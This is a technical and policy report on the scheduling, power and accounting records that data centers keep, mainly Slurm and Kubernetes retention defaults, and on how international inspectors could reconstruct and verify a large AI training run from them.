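# The training, scheduling and power records that data centers keep today

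## What a training run leaves behind and what an inspector would want to know

A data center is a building that houses many computers and the power, cooling and network equipment they need. Companies that develop AI models use data centers for training, which means repeatedly adjusting a model's internal numbers to improve its output. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialized chips working together for weeks or months. Because the work is expensive and often breaks down, operators record for their own purposes which jobs ran, which machines they ran on, how much power the machines drew, and which customer or department should pay.

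Researchers in arms control and AI policy are interested in these records because states that agreed to limit large training runs, or just to declare them, would each want some way to check the others. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) calls training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) a "reasonably visible industrial event" because it takes chips, power and coordination. He adds that an agreement could compel data centers to produce logs of how their machines have been used. What an inspector could learn from those logs depends on what the software records and how long the records are kept.

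### Chips, racks, jobs and bills

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models, describes the physical side of training in unusual detail, though the hardware is now two generations old. Meta trained the largest model on up to 16,384 NVIDIA H100 chips. Each server holds eight chips, and each rack holds two servers. Network switches connect 192 racks into a pod of 3,072 chips, and eight pods in one building form a cluster of about 24,000 chips. A job scheduler, the software that decides which job runs on which machines and when, assigned the training work to the chips.

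Each chip computes its share of a training step, and all the chips exchange results before the next step begins. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting training speed, notes that one failed chip can therefore halt the entire job. Engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state partway through training, and restart from the latest one. Over 54 days, Meta counted 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected. A single training run may therefore appear in a scheduler's records as a long series of starts and stops, which an inspector would have to piece together. When all the chips pause at once, the building's power draw can also swing by tens of megawatts.

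A smaller, more recent training run shows the records more clearly. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes the training of a Korean model called Solar Open on 504 NVIDIA B200 chips in late 2025. Every 30 seconds, monitoring software collected about 751 kinds of telemetry (measurements that machines report automatically and repeatedly), from chip temperature to storage traffic. During the main phase, the chips were busy more than 99% of the time, except for brief dips roughly every two hours and 13 minutes. Each dip coincided with a burst of writing to storage as the system saved a checkpoint. The analysts found 523 checkpoints from storage traffic alone.

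Five organizations took part in that run. SK Telecom operated the cloud service, Upstage developed the model, Lablup supplied the scheduler, NVIDIA the hardware and VAST Data the storage. They pooled their measurements because no single team could diagnose faults alone, and an inspector looking at a less cooperative group would face the same difficulty. When a developer rents its chips, the cloud company also holds records. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), cloud companies already record the types of chip allocated, chip-hours consumed, power draw and network use for commercial reasons. A chip-hour, the industry's usual billing unit, is one AI chip in use, or reserved for use, for one hour, so a customer can pay for a chip that sits idle.

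### The example run

Suppose that 10,000 H100-class chips train one model for 90 days. The rest follows from a few multiplications.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and racks | 8 chips per server, 16 per rack | 1,250 servers, 625 racks |
| Chip-hours | 10,000 × 24 × 90 | 21.6 million |
| Operations | 21.6 million × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.40 | about 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
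| Power | 10,000 × 1.4 kW | 14 MW |
| Energy | 14 MW × 2,160 hours | about 30 GWh |

An operation here is a single addition or multiplication. The calculation uses the formula that *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes for audits of cloud companies, which multiplies peak speed, utilization, active seconds and the number of chips. An H100's peak is about 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Real workloads fall well short of that because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Meta reported utilization of 38 to 43% for its largest Llama 3 model, or around 400 trillion operations per second per chip, so 40% is a fair assumption. The chip itself draws at most 700 watts, and the example allows another 700 for its share of the server, the network and the cooling.

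If Meta's 16,384 chips had run throughout the 54 days in which it counted interruptions, they would have logged 21.2 million chip-hours, almost exactly as many as the example run. At the same rate of interruption per chip-hour, the example run would stop about 470 times. Meta's full training run used somewhat more operations than the example, 3.8 × 10²⁵ in total.

The example also meets the definition of "large-scale" used in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which is thousands of high-end chips over multiple months. It is no longer large by frontier standards. By the paper's account, the frontier was already nearing hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. Every figure except the 90 days scales in proportion to the number of chips, so a run with ten times as many would need 140 MW.

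"Utilization" can refer to two different measurements. The 99% in Lablup's telemetry is the share of time in which a chip was busy with anything at all, while the 40% in the example is useful arithmetic as a share of the theoretical maximum. A chip can be busy all day and still do less than half the arithmetic it is capable of. An inspector who put 99% into the formula would get about 7.6 × 10²⁵ operations, two and a half times the example's total. Downtime has a smaller effect. The example treats 40% as an average over all 90 days. If the chips reached 40% only while running and lost a tenth of the time to failures, the total would drop to about 2.8 × 10²⁵.

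### Compute accounting

A state could cheat on a limit by building a secret data center or by lying about what it was doing in a known one. Compute accounting addresses undeclared work in known data centers by checking that the declared uses of a set of chips add up to all the work those chips could have done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a version in which the operator keeps a registry of what its chips did, lets a verifier test the entries, and then argues that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

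The result of the subtraction depends on the chip utilization the verifier assumes. Suppose the example run's operator declares a model that took 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and the verifier confirms it. To convert those operations into chip-hours, Baker and colleagues divide them by the chip's peak hourly output times an assumed utilization. They want that assumption set high so that an unusually efficient operator cannot hide spare capacity. At 40% utilization the declared model accounts for all 21.6 million chip-hours, but at 50% it accounts for only 17.3 million. The unexplained 4.3 million chip-hours equal 2,000 chips working for the full 90 days, which is close to a large-scale use in its own right. Yet the operator may have hidden nothing and just written slower code than the verifier expected.

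Baker and colleagues offer two other methods. In the first, a verifier could estimate how many operations the chips performed by multiplying their power draw at each moment by the operations they complete per unit of energy, then adding up the results. That ratio of operations to energy changes with the type of work, the temperature and the wear on the chip. Chips also repeat some calculations by design, since redoing a calculation can be more efficient than storing its result. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared at 10²⁵ operations for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Unless the verifier can tell honest repetition from something else, the operator could hide other work in the difference. The second method compares the pattern of power or network use over time with the pattern the declared work should produce, though an operator might find ways to imitate it.

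All three methods assume that inspectors have trusted meters in place before the work begins. For a run that finished last year there are no such meters, and the total has to come from whatever the operator, its suppliers and its electricity company happened to keep. Testing the declared part also takes old material. A verifier can rerun short segments of a training run on trusted machines to see whether the results match, but for that the operator must still have the checkpoints, the training data, the settings and even the random seed, the number that fixed the run's chance choices. So MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's paper, from the research institute that published it, puts logging for later audits at the head of its list of ways to check for forbidden training. (Proposals for exactly what operators should store are a separate matter.)

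### Four questions for any record

An inspector examining a past training run would want to know which chips existed, who used them, what the chips were doing and how much work they did. Most records help answer only one or two of these questions.

Every other check depends on the number and type of chips, because these limit how much computation an operator can perform in a given time. In 16-bit arithmetic, 10,000 H100s cannot perform more than about 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. The limit is higher in 8-bit arithmetic, which the Solar Open team used for part of its work. If an inventory leaves out 2,000 chips, all the later calculations can agree with each other and still be wrong. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe a broader risk, that an operator who opens one information system to inspectors might keep a secret parallel one.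 Evidence from outside the operator's control offers some protection. They think data on a country's electricity infrastructure can help to reveal undisclosed data centers, although it reveals very little about the computing inside them.

Job records and bills can help identify who used the chips. A job record is the scheduler's entry for one job, and it lists the account that submitted the job, the time it ran and the machines it was given. The account name may not lead to the organization that wanted the model. Daley points out that a run spread over several firms or countries becomes a problem of accounting and attribution. In that case, no single operator's records would cover the whole run.

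An inspector would find it hardest to work out what the chips were doing. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation or financial modeling. Harack and colleagues hold that detailed readings from equipment inside the data center do not yet identify the work reliably either, even when nobody is trying to disguise it. A state might well try to. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an operator could slow its training by a fifth to make it resemble inference (running a finished model), and they think a government could accept the loss. Code, settings and checkpoints would identify the work far better, but they are also what a developer least wants an inspector to see.

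Chip-hours alone give only a very rough estimate of the amount of work done, since utilization can vary from below 1% to around 90%, according to Baker and colleagues. For the example's 21.6 million chip-hours, the total could be anywhere from under 10²⁴ operations to nearly 7 × 10²⁵. The range narrows a great deal if the inspector knows that the chips were training one large model, because published utilization figures for such runs cluster around 40 or 50%. A record of what the chips were doing is therefore useful even to an inspector who cares only about the total number of operations.

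### Defaults, practices and duties

An inspector cannot use a record that was deleted before they arrived, and "the logs last 30 days" can mean three different things.

A claim about how long a record is kept may describe a software default, a site's practice or a retention duty. A default is how long the software keeps the record if the operator changes no setting. The operator can lengthen or shorten that time, or copy the data elsewhere before it expires. The best evidence of a site's practice is usually the site's own documentation, and the site can change its practice next month. A retention duty is a rule that obliges an operator to keep stated records for a stated time. Only a duty gives an outsider grounds to demand the record, and even then somebody has to check that the operator complied.

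Lablup provides a documented case of site practice. From a months-long training campaign, 55 days of telemetry and 73 days of training-session logs survived for analysis. Disk space would be a poor reason to keep so little. The telemetry came to about 126 gigabytes before compression, while storage use on the Solar Open cluster grew by some 510 terabytes over the same 55 days, mostly because checkpoints accumulated. Scaling the telemetry figure by servers and days gives roughly 4 terabytes for the example run.

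Frontier laboratories publish little of this kind. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) says they probably track their computing "meticulously" for cost control and planning, which is a reasonable inference from how much they spend. Outsiders can make only rough estimates from that spending. Meta has been more open than most. A survey, *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), draws on the company's training records for an earlier model, OPT-175B, which document more than 40 interruptions in two weeks on 992 chips. Such publications show that Meta kept detailed records long enough to count the failures, but not whether the underlying files still exist.

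Laboratories have reasons besides habit to disclose little. Daley warns that a series of even very general reports on chip use could expose the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, and that outage patterns could expose how reliable a country's computing base is. For most frontier sites, the public evidence on how long records are kept is therefore limited to software defaults and legal requirements (some laws now set thresholds for training compute). Defaults are weak evidence about the companies that matter most, because the largest developers often write their own tools. Meta scheduled its Llama 3 training with an in-house system called MAST, so the default settings of a publicly available scheduler are not evidence of how long Meta keeps its job records.

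## Slurm job accounting

Slurm is a free, open-source job scheduler built for government supercomputers and now also used by companies that train AI models. It can keep a database of every job it runs, so an inspector who wanted to know which machines a developer used in a given period would probably ask for that database first.

### Who uses Slurm

In December 2025 NVIDIA bought SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, for an undisclosed price. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia strengthens open-source strategy with SchedMD acquisition*, SchedMD had about 40 employees, and its customers included CoreWeave, a cloud company. NVIDIA said in its announcement that Slurm runs on more than half of the top 10 and top 100 machines in the TOP500, a public ranking of supercomputers. NVIDIA's later post, *Running Large-Scale GPU Workloads on Kubernetes with Slurm*, gives a share of over 65% for the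 whole list.

Those figures describe supercomputers, and many large commercial AI clusters are not in the ranking. The best evidence for AI laboratories is an April 2026 Reuters report in which Cherney and Nellis named Meta, Anthropic and the French company Mistral as users of Slurm for some tasks, "including elements of AI training". OpenAI told them it uses a different method. The other three companies did not respond to requests for comment. Slurm's records therefore probably cover some frontier training, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

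Some of the engineers and executives who spoke to Cherney and Nellis feared that NVIDIA would favor its own chips in Slurm's updates. Inspectors would instead be concerned that the company that makes many of the chips now also maintains the software that counts them. The open-source license helps because anyone can read the code, but it also lets an operator change the code, for instance to leave certain jobs out of the database.

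### From submission to database row

To run a job, a user writes a short script that specifies how many machines the job needs and for how long. The textbook chapter *Running batch jobs on HPC systems* (Poldrack, 2026) describes a scientist submitting such a script on Stanford's Sherlock supercomputer. Slurm returns the job number 14653975 and places the job in a queue with more than 8,000 others, almost 2,000 of which are still waiting to start.

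When enough machines are free, Slurm's control program allocates them to the job and starts the script. It also sends details of the job to a second program, SlurmDBD, which writes them to a MySQL or MariaDB database. Each job has a main entry and further entries for its steps, the separate programs that the script launches. After the job ends, anyone with permission can read the entries with the `sacct` command.

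Slurm records no accounting data until the operator configures it to, according to SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits*. The `nojobs` option lets an operator enforce limits on users without storing any job information. Slurm can also lose records if SlurmDBD stops responding, because the control program holds new records in a queue and starts to drop them once the queue is full.

The manual page for the reading command, SchedMD's *sacct*, lists more than 120 fields. An inspector would need only a few of them.

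| Field | Contents | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| User, Account | Login name and the account the job ran under | The operator chooses both names |
| Submit, Start, End, Elapsed | Times of submission, start and end, and the running time | Slurm resets the submission time if it requeues the job |
| NodeList | Names of the servers (Slurm calls them nodes) | Only a hardware inventory can link a name to a machine |
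| AllocTRES | Allocated resources, such as servers, processors and memory | Includes AI chips only if the operator tracks them |
| ConsumedEnergy | Energy in joules | Accurate only if no other job shared the servers |
| State, FailedNode | How the job ended, and which server's failure stopped it | "Failed" can mean a software bug or a broken machine |
| SubmitLine, WorkDir, StdOut | The command that submitted the job, its working folder and its output file | The files may no longer exist |

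The last row could be useful because Slurm records where the job was told to write the training program's output, though it does not store the output itself in its database.

### What Slurm keeps by default

By default, Slurm keeps job records indefinitely unless the operator sets a time limit, according to the manual for version 26.05 (reproduced in ManKier's *slurmdbd.conf*) and the February 2025 edition (SchedMD's *slurmdbd.conf*). An operator who sets a limit permanently loses records older than it, unless they also turn on archiving, which is off by default. Archiving copies old records to files that Slurm can reload. By default those files go into `/tmp`, which many Linux systems clear when they restart, so the archived records could also be lost unless the operator changes the location.

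The manual also includes a sample configuration, which is not the default but which an administrator might copy. With these settings, Slurm deletes steps after one month without archiving them. After 12 months, it archives job records and removes them from the database. After 24 months, it deletes the totals of the resources each user and account consumed. For a year after a job record is removed, an inspector could still see in the database how much the account had used, but could not separate one training run from the account's other jobs.

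The 12-month retention period starts when each job ends, so the records of a training run that stopped and restarted many times are deleted in stages. Suppose the example run of 10,000 chips lasted from January 1 to March 31, 2026, and left several hundred records. Under the sample settings, Slurm purges old records at the start of each month, so the January records would be deleted around the beginning of February 2027, and those from February and March would follow one month at a time. To an inspector who arrived in mid-February 2027, the run would seem to have started in February 2026.

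Slurm does not record the use of AI chips by default. SchedMD's *Trackable RESources (TRES)* lists what Slurm tracks on every system: processors, memory, energy, servers, disk use, two other measures of memory use, and a billing figure. The operator cannot remove any of these but has to add GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of AI chip that NVIDIA makes) by hand. If the operator did not add them, an inspector could calculate how many chips a job used by multiplying its number of servers by eight, provided that an inventory confirmed eight chips per server and the job had used whole servers.

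If a job requests GPUs without naming a type, Slurm may also record a different type from the one it allocated, according to an older manual page, DOKK's *slurm.conf*. This would matter in a cluster that mixed H100s and A100s, since an A100 performs about a third as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100.

Slurm stores job scripts only if the operator enables this. Before version 26.05, which Garey (2026) announced for SchedMD on May 26, an operator who stored scripts had to keep them for as long as the job records. The new version has separate purge settings for scripts and for job environments (the system settings in force when each job ran). If the operator leaves the purge settings unset, Slurm purges scripts and environments along with the job records.

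### What two administrators chose

The separate settings came out of a request from the physics department of the Technical University of Denmark, which never purges its job records. In the support ticket *Plans to introduce purging parameters for the database job_script_table?*, Nielsen (2025) wrote that he wanted to store job scripts as well, so that staff could help users whose jobs had failed, but needed only about seven days' worth. He had decided to store none because, without a separate purge setting, the scripts would pile up forever and slow down software upgrades. He guessed that most sites would have no use for scripts after a few weeks.

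The change could help inspectors, because more sites may store scripts now that they can delete them without losing their job records. But the same settings also make it easy to delete the script, the best evidence of what a job was for, years before the record of who ran it. Few administrators may have noticed the change so far. Nielsen pointed out in *Purging of job_script and job_env from the database in 26.05*, a post to other users the day after the release, that the release notes did not mention it.

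In August 2024, another administrator told the Slurm users' mailing list that he had three years of job records and no need to track anything (Young 2024, *Manually initiating a DB purge*). He planned to keep only the last 12 months, which meant deleting about two years of records. He first set the limit at 1,000 days, so that only a few dozen records would be deleted, and intended to lower it in steps to 365. The first records deleted would be the test jobs from when he started the cluster. Young did not mention cost or secrecy, and no rule seems to have required him to keep the records.

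Clusters also differ in what they are set to record. In January 2023, a user at Washington University in St. Louis posted a cluster's configuration in the SchedMD support ticket *not enough job data stored in slurm database*. The cluster tracked GPUs and stored users' comments on their jobs, but not the job scripts.

These are the practices of three individual sites, none of which is known for training frontier models. Frontier laboratories that use Slurm have not published their purge settings.

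### Eleven months of records at Meta

Meta has come closest to showing what an AI company can learn from its Slurm records. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) analyzes 11 months of data from two Meta research clusters, with about 16,000 and 8,000 A100 chips. The data covered 4 million jobs and more than 150 million chip-hours. Meta's researchers wanted to know why jobs failed, but an inspector would do much of the same analysis.

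One study combined Slurm's records of each job's size, duration and outcome with health checks that ran on every server every five minutes. The researchers needed the health checks to identify hardware faults because Slurm's labels are vague. Slurm marked 24% of jobs on the larger cluster as failed and only 0.1% as stopped by a faulty server. To find hardware faults among the failed jobs, the researchers looked for health-check alarms raised between ten minutes before and five minutes after a job ended. They concluded that hardware problems hit 0.2% of jobs, which together accounted for 18.7% of running time. The job records alone would have been enough to calculate chip-hours, but the researchers needed the health checks to explain the failures.

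The paper's totals also agree with one another. The two clusters together received about 11,600 jobs a day, which comes to 3.9 million over 11 months. In that time, 24,000 chips running continuously would provide about 193 million chip-hours. The paper reports average utilization of 83% on one cluster and 85% on the other. If utilization means the share of the cluster in use by jobs, the jobs should have used around 160 million chip-hours, which is consistent with the paper's figure of "over 150 million".

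By the same arithmetic, between 30 and 40 million chip-hours belong to no job, even though Meta described these clusters as fully loaded. This makes compute accounting harder. Some of those chips must have been in servers awaiting repair, and others were probably free in groups too small for the next job in the queue. The gap is larger than the 21.6 million chip-hours of the example run, but A100s are slower, so it represents about half as much computation. An inspector who found such a gap would want Slurm's event records, which show when servers were down. Slurm also keeps these forever by default, but the manual's sample settings move them out of the database after a month.

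Job records are also good at separating large runs from small ones. On Meta's clusters more than 90% of jobs used less than one server, and all of these together took less than 10% of chip time. Jobs with at least 256 chips used 66% of the time on the larger cluster and 52% on the smaller. An inspector looking for large training runs could therefore set aside most of the 4 million records at once. (A developer who expected this could split a run into many small jobs that exchange results over the network, though a large group of jobs that always started and stopped together would look odd.)

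Reconstructing a training run is harder. Meta limited each job to seven days, so a run that lasted several weeks needed several jobs. When a failed health check ended a job, Slurm put it back in the queue under the same job number. One job with 1,024 chips failed and returned to the queue 35 times. Kokolis and colleagues therefore grouped related jobs, sometimes with different job numbers, into what they call a "job run". Meta's staff could ask one another which jobs belonged together, but an outsider would have to work it out from accounts, job names, folders and times.

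### The example run as a query

Suppose that the developer of the example model ran all the training under an account called `modelx`. An inspector, or an administrator with the inspector looking on, could ask for the records like this:

```
sacct --allclusters --allusers --allocations --duplicates \
      --accounts=modelx --starttime=2026-01-01 --endtime=2026-04-01 \
      --parsable2 \
      --format=jobid,sluid,user,start,end,elapsedraw,state,nodelist,alloctres
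```

Several `sacct` options help prevent incomplete results. By default, the command covers only the cluster where it runs, and ordinary users see only their own jobs. The `--allocations` option leaves out job steps, because including them would count the same chips twice.

The most important `sacct` option is `--duplicates`. Without it, `sacct` shows only the latest of the records that share a job number. Records usually share a number because a job was requeued. Slurm also restarts its numbering after 67,043,328, according to *CUG 2026 Slurm and Slinky Roadmap Update* (Jacobsen, 2026), but at the 7,200 jobs a day of Meta's larger cluster, reaching that number would take 25 years. Since version 25.11, Slurm has also given each run of a job its own identifier, the SLUID, which it never reuses, so an inspector can tell the restarts apart.

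Meta's research clusters had 6.5 and 2.3 failures per thousand server-days. At those rates the example run would stop between about 260 and 730 times, a range that includes the 470 estimated from Llama 3. Assume 470 stops, each followed by ten minutes in which the chips belong to no job, and assume that each restart creates a new record. The query would then return 471 rows, beginning perhaps like this:

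| Row | Start | Seconds elapsed | Chips | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jan 1, 00:00 | 18,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| 2 | Jan 1, 05:10 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 25,000 |
| 3 | Jan 1, 07:50 | 21,600 | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| 4 to 471 | | 7,445,400 | 10,000 | 20.7 million |
| Total | | 7,494,000 | | 20.8 million |

For each row, the inspector multiplies the number of chips by the elapsed seconds and divides by 3,600 to get chip-hours. The total is about 4% less than the 21.6 million chip-hours in the original calculation because it leaves out the time between restarts. If Slurm had requeued the job under the same job number every time and the inspector had forgotten `--duplicates`, the query would have returned a single row of about 44,000 chip-hours, or 0.2% of the total.

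Slurm could record far fewer rows than this, because some training software restarts a failed program without giving up its machines. The record would then show one long job with many steps. The total chip time would be slightly higher, since the chips would stay allocated to the job during the restarts.

### What the total leaves unknown

The query finds only jobs that ran under the `modelx` account. If the developer used a second account, the inspector would have to search for other large jobs in the same period and ask about each one. Chips that Slurm did not manage would not appear in either search.

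The operator also controls the database. A SchedMD engineer told Nielsen that the company advises against editing the accounting tables by hand because it is easy to delete the wrong rows, but an administrator could presumably delete chosen rows on purpose. Slurm can log the address and user behind each request to SlurmDBD, but only if the operator turns that option on, and the log would not capture a change made directly in MySQL. Some cloud customers may have slightly more records. In April 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, added scheduler audit logs to its managed version of Slurm, along with the option of sending SlurmDBD's own logs to Amazon's storage services (AWS 2026).

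Missing records do not prove tampering, however. One recent version of Slurm had a fault that could produce the message "No records archived" when there were records to archive. SchedMD fixed it in May 2026 (Garey, 2026, *We are pleased to announce the availability of Slurm versions 25.11.6*). An inspector would need to know which version the site was running when the gap appeared.

Even a complete total of chip-hours does not measure how hard the chips worked. At 40% utilization, 20.8 million chip-hours would amount to about 3.0 × 10²⁵ operations, but the utilization figure has to come from another source. Kokolis and colleagues left this kind of utilization out of their study because it is difficult to apply across a whole cluster. They also had no reliable way to track how much running time was productive, so they assumed plausible values, such as five minutes for each restart.

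Some of the recorded time is work that the chips repeated after a failure. One estimate by Kokolis and colleagues assumes that jobs save a checkpoint every hour, which was typical for larger jobs on Meta's clusters, and so lose an average of half an hour of work per failure. On that assumption, the example run would lose 2.35 million chip-hours, or 11% of its total. More frequent checkpoints would reduce the loss.

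If an operator tracks GPUs, Slurm also has fields for their memory use and utilization, which could narrow the range. Utilization here probably means the share of time a chip was busy, not the share of its maximum arithmetic rate that it reached. `sacct` reports utilization as zero unless the query includes job steps, and a site that followed the manual's sample settings would have deleted the step records after a month.

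An inspector can make a rougher check with the energy field. At their maximum of 700 watts, the chips alone would use 14.6 gigawatt-hours over 20.8 million chip-hours, and the rest of each server would add to that. If the recorded energy is only a fraction of this and the inspector trusts the sensors behind it, the inspector can conclude that the chips spent much of their time idle or on light work.

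The stored script is the best clue in the database to a job's purpose, because a user can name a job anything. But the script may only start a program in another folder, and then the inspector would need that program too. If the developer had stored scripts and kept them for seven days, as Nielsen wanted to do, Slurm could have deleted the first ones while the model was still training.

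## Kubernetes and in-house schedulers

Kubernetes is free software that runs programs across many servers and replaces any program that fails. NVIDIA calls it "the standard platform for managing GPU infrastructure at scale", so for some training runs an inspector would have to look for scheduling records in Kubernetes instead of Slurm, or in both.

Kubernetes has no equivalent of Slurm's job database, which records every job and by default never deletes an entry. Kubernetes users describe what they want to run, and the software repeatedly compares that description with what is running and corrects any difference. This requires only the current state of the cluster, which Kubernetes stores in a database called etcd. When an entry changes, the earlier version remains until Kubernetes next clears out old versions, which it does every five minutes by default, according to the *kube-apiserver*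 manual page for Kubernetes 1.35.

### Jobs and pods

A user starts a training run by submitting a Job, an entry that specifies the program, how many copies of it to run and how many chips each copy needs. Kubernetes then creates a pod for each copy, made up of the running program and its share of chips and memory. If each pod takes a whole eight-chip server, the example run needs 1,250 pods.

While these entries exist, they contain much of what an inspector would find in a Slurm job record. A Job's entry lists its creation, start and completion times, its command, and how many pods succeeded and failed. Each pod's entry names the server it ran on. But the sample entries in Kubernetes' *Jobs*, the project's main page on the subject, have no field for the person who submitted the Job, only one for the namespace, a named division of the cluster that often belongs to one team.

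The start time can also be misleading, because Kubernetes resets it to the current time when a suspended Job resumes. A run that was paused and resumed on day 60 would seem to have started that day, and the inspector would have to notice that the creation time was two months earlier.

By default, a finished Job stays in the cluster until a user deletes it. The same page says that finished Jobs are "usually no longer needed" and that keeping them puts pressure on the server that handles requests. Deleting a Job also deletes its pods. Users can set a timer to do this automatically, and the page's example uses 100 seconds. According to Kubernetes' *Automatic Cleanup for Finished Jobs*, administrators can set such a timer on every Job in the cluster and can add one to Jobs that have already finished.

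Pod entries are more easily lost than Job entries. By default in version 1.36, Kubernetes starts deleting finished pods once the cluster has more than 12,500 of them, according to Kubernetes' *Feature Gates*. Kubernetes also removes the entry of any pod whose server has left the cluster (Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* lists the conditions), so a company that returned its rented servers after a run would lose its record of which ones it had used.

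Following security advice can shorten the retention of pod entries further. An item from a widely used security checklist, on the website of the security company Tenable, warns that 12,500 finished pods may be more than a system can sustain. An older edition, also on Tenable's site, gives 10 as an example of a suitable limit. With that setting, Kubernetes would delete nearly all of the example run's pod entries soon after the pods finished.

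### Events and audit logs

Kubernetes also produces events, short notices that it has, for example, created a pod or suspended a Job. They would help an inspector reconstruct interruptions, but by default Kubernetes keeps them for only one hour. Kubernetes' *Events* describes them as "informative, best-effort, supplemental data". Deleting them quickly reduces the load on etcd, the database where Kubernetes stores them, according to *Kubernetes Event Disappears After 60mins*, a help page from Platform9, which sells managed Kubernetes.

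Other vendors' defaults are hardly longer. Huawei Cloud's *How Long Are the Events of a Workload Stored?* (2025) gives a retention period of one hour, down from 24 in early versions. Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, OpenShift, keeps events for three hours, but a customer complained in *Events older than 3 hr are not getting purged automatically in RHOCP4* that older events remained and that listing events had become extremely slow. Red Hat declined to act on the report. An inspector might occasionally find older events because of a fault like this, but could not rely on it.

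An audit log, which records who gave which command and when, would fill the biggest gap in the Job entry. In a self-managed cluster, Kubernetes writes no audit log until the operator supplies a policy file and a place to store the log. (Cloud companies' managed services have their own arrangements.) The policy also sets the level of detail. At the level that Kubernetes' *Auditing* calls "Metadata", the log would show which user created a Job and when, but not how many chips the Job requested. At the "Request" level, it would include the whole Job description, so an inspector could recover the chip count and the command even if the user had since deleted the Job. The log would also show who deleted it.

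Two security guides recommend keeping Kubernetes API server audit logs for at least 30 days. One, a checklist item on Tenable, adds "or as appropriate". The other, a US Defense Department guide reproduced in STIG Viewer's *The Kubernetes API Server audit log retention must be set* (2026), treats a shorter setting as a security failing. The Defense Department applies its guide to its own systems, and neither document requires a private AI laboratory to keep the logs.

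The setting that both guides put at 30 days is also a maximum age. Other settings limit the size and number of log files, which can cause entries to be deleted much sooner. Kubernetes' documentation gives the example of a server that receives 100 requests a second and writes two audit entries for each. If each entry takes up one kilobyte and the operator allows ten files of 100 megabytes, the log fills in about 83 minutes, after which each new file replaces the oldest. The inspector would need to check the dates in the files to see how far back the log goes.

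### The example run, one day later

Suppose the example run ended at midnight on March 31, 2026, on a self-managed cluster with default settings, and an inspector arrives 24 hours later. Under those settings, Kubernetes marks a Job as failed after six pod failures, and one crash in a training run can make hundreds of pods fail. So assume that the developer submitted a new Job after each of the 470 interruptions, that nobody has deleted anything, and that the cluster has run nothing else.

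| Record | What remains | What the inspector could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | All 471 | Times, chips requested, command, namespace |
| Pods | At most 12,500 entries | Which servers ran the most recent attempts |
| Events | None | Nothing |
| Audit log | None, because it was never on | Nothing |

The inspector could use the Job entries to rebuild the table of starts and stops from the Slurm example, with the same total of about 20.8 million chip-hours, but could not check most of that total against particular machines. Over 90 days the run would have used up to 588,750 pods (471 attempts with 1,250 each). Even if every attempt left all its pod entries behind, the 12,500 that Kubernetes keeps would cover only the last ten attempts, or about two days of training.

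All of this depends on the developer not having deleted the Jobs. A user with the right permissions can delete all 471 with one command, and their pods would go with them. If each Job had carried the 100-second timer, the last of them would have disappeared within minutes of the end of training. The inspector would still find a list of the 1,250 servers, because they are part of the cluster's present state, but no sign of what they had been doing.

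A 30-day audit log would help, but only for the final third of the run. On April 1 it would go back to about March 2 and cover roughly 150 of the restarts, with the account name for each. It would no longer include the request that started the run in January.

### What operators add

Operators who want a history have to copy records out of Kubernetes. Platform9's help page suggests Eventrouter, a program that forwards events to permanent storage. KubeArchive copies Jobs and pods, and can save a copy when someone deletes the original. Its operator writes the rules for what to save. One sample rule in the documentation archives pods on deletion only if they succeeded. For a run that stopped 470 times, that rule would preserve only the last attempt. KubeArchive's cluster-wide rules apply only in namespaces that have their own KubeArchive configuration, so an archive can omit a whole team's work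 even if no one has tampered with it.

Training sites often need queueing software as well, because Kubernetes normally places each pod independently and a training job needs all its pods at once. In version 1.36, the built-in feature for starting pods together was still experimental and off by default. Two add-ons for this, Kueue and Volcano, create their own entries for each job. Volcano keeps finished jobs unless a user sets a timer. Kueue's *Setup garbage-collection of workload* says that entries are kept indefinitely by default, but it also shows operators how to change this, and its sample configuration deletes entries after an hour. The original Kubernetes Job can remain after Kueue's entry is deleted, so an inspector should look for both.

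### Slurm on top of Kubernetes

Slinky, an open-source project from Slurm's developer SchedMD, gives a Kubernetes cluster something much closer to a permanent record of its jobs. Its main component, slurm-operator, runs a complete Slurm system, including the accounting program SlurmDBD, inside pods. NVIDIA uses it daily to train language models, including on clusters with more than 8,000 chips, close to the scale of the example run.

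When a cluster uses Slinky to run Slurm on Kubernetes, the Kubernetes entries show little about individual training runs, because Slinky places one long-lived worker pod on each server and many Slurm jobs can run in the same pod. The job history is in Slurm's database, which the operator can put inside or outside the Kubernetes cluster. An inspector would prefer it outside, because dismantling the cluster after a run might otherwise destroy the job records too.

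Slinky also makes the server names in those records harder to trace to physical machines, because Slurm treats each worker pod as a server and a pod can move between machines. To find the machine, an inspector might need the pod entry, which Kubernetes may have deleted. Version 1.1.0 of slurm-operator added an option that ties each worker to one machine, which would make old job records easier to match to a hardware inventory. Slinky can also attach Slurm job numbers to chip measurements, though how long those measurements are kept depends on the monitoring database.

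### In-house schedulers and published traces

Some of the largest companies wrote their own schedulers, such as Google's Borg and Meta's MAST. Outsiders cannot look up in a manual how long these private systems keep records by default. The best public evidence comes from traces, which are extracts of job records that companies release for research. Google's trace from May 2011 covers 29 days and more than 650,000 jobs. It includes coded user names, times, and requests for processors and memory. It does not cover AI chips, but four later traces do.

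| Trace | Period | Jobs | Main job fields |
|---|---|---|---|
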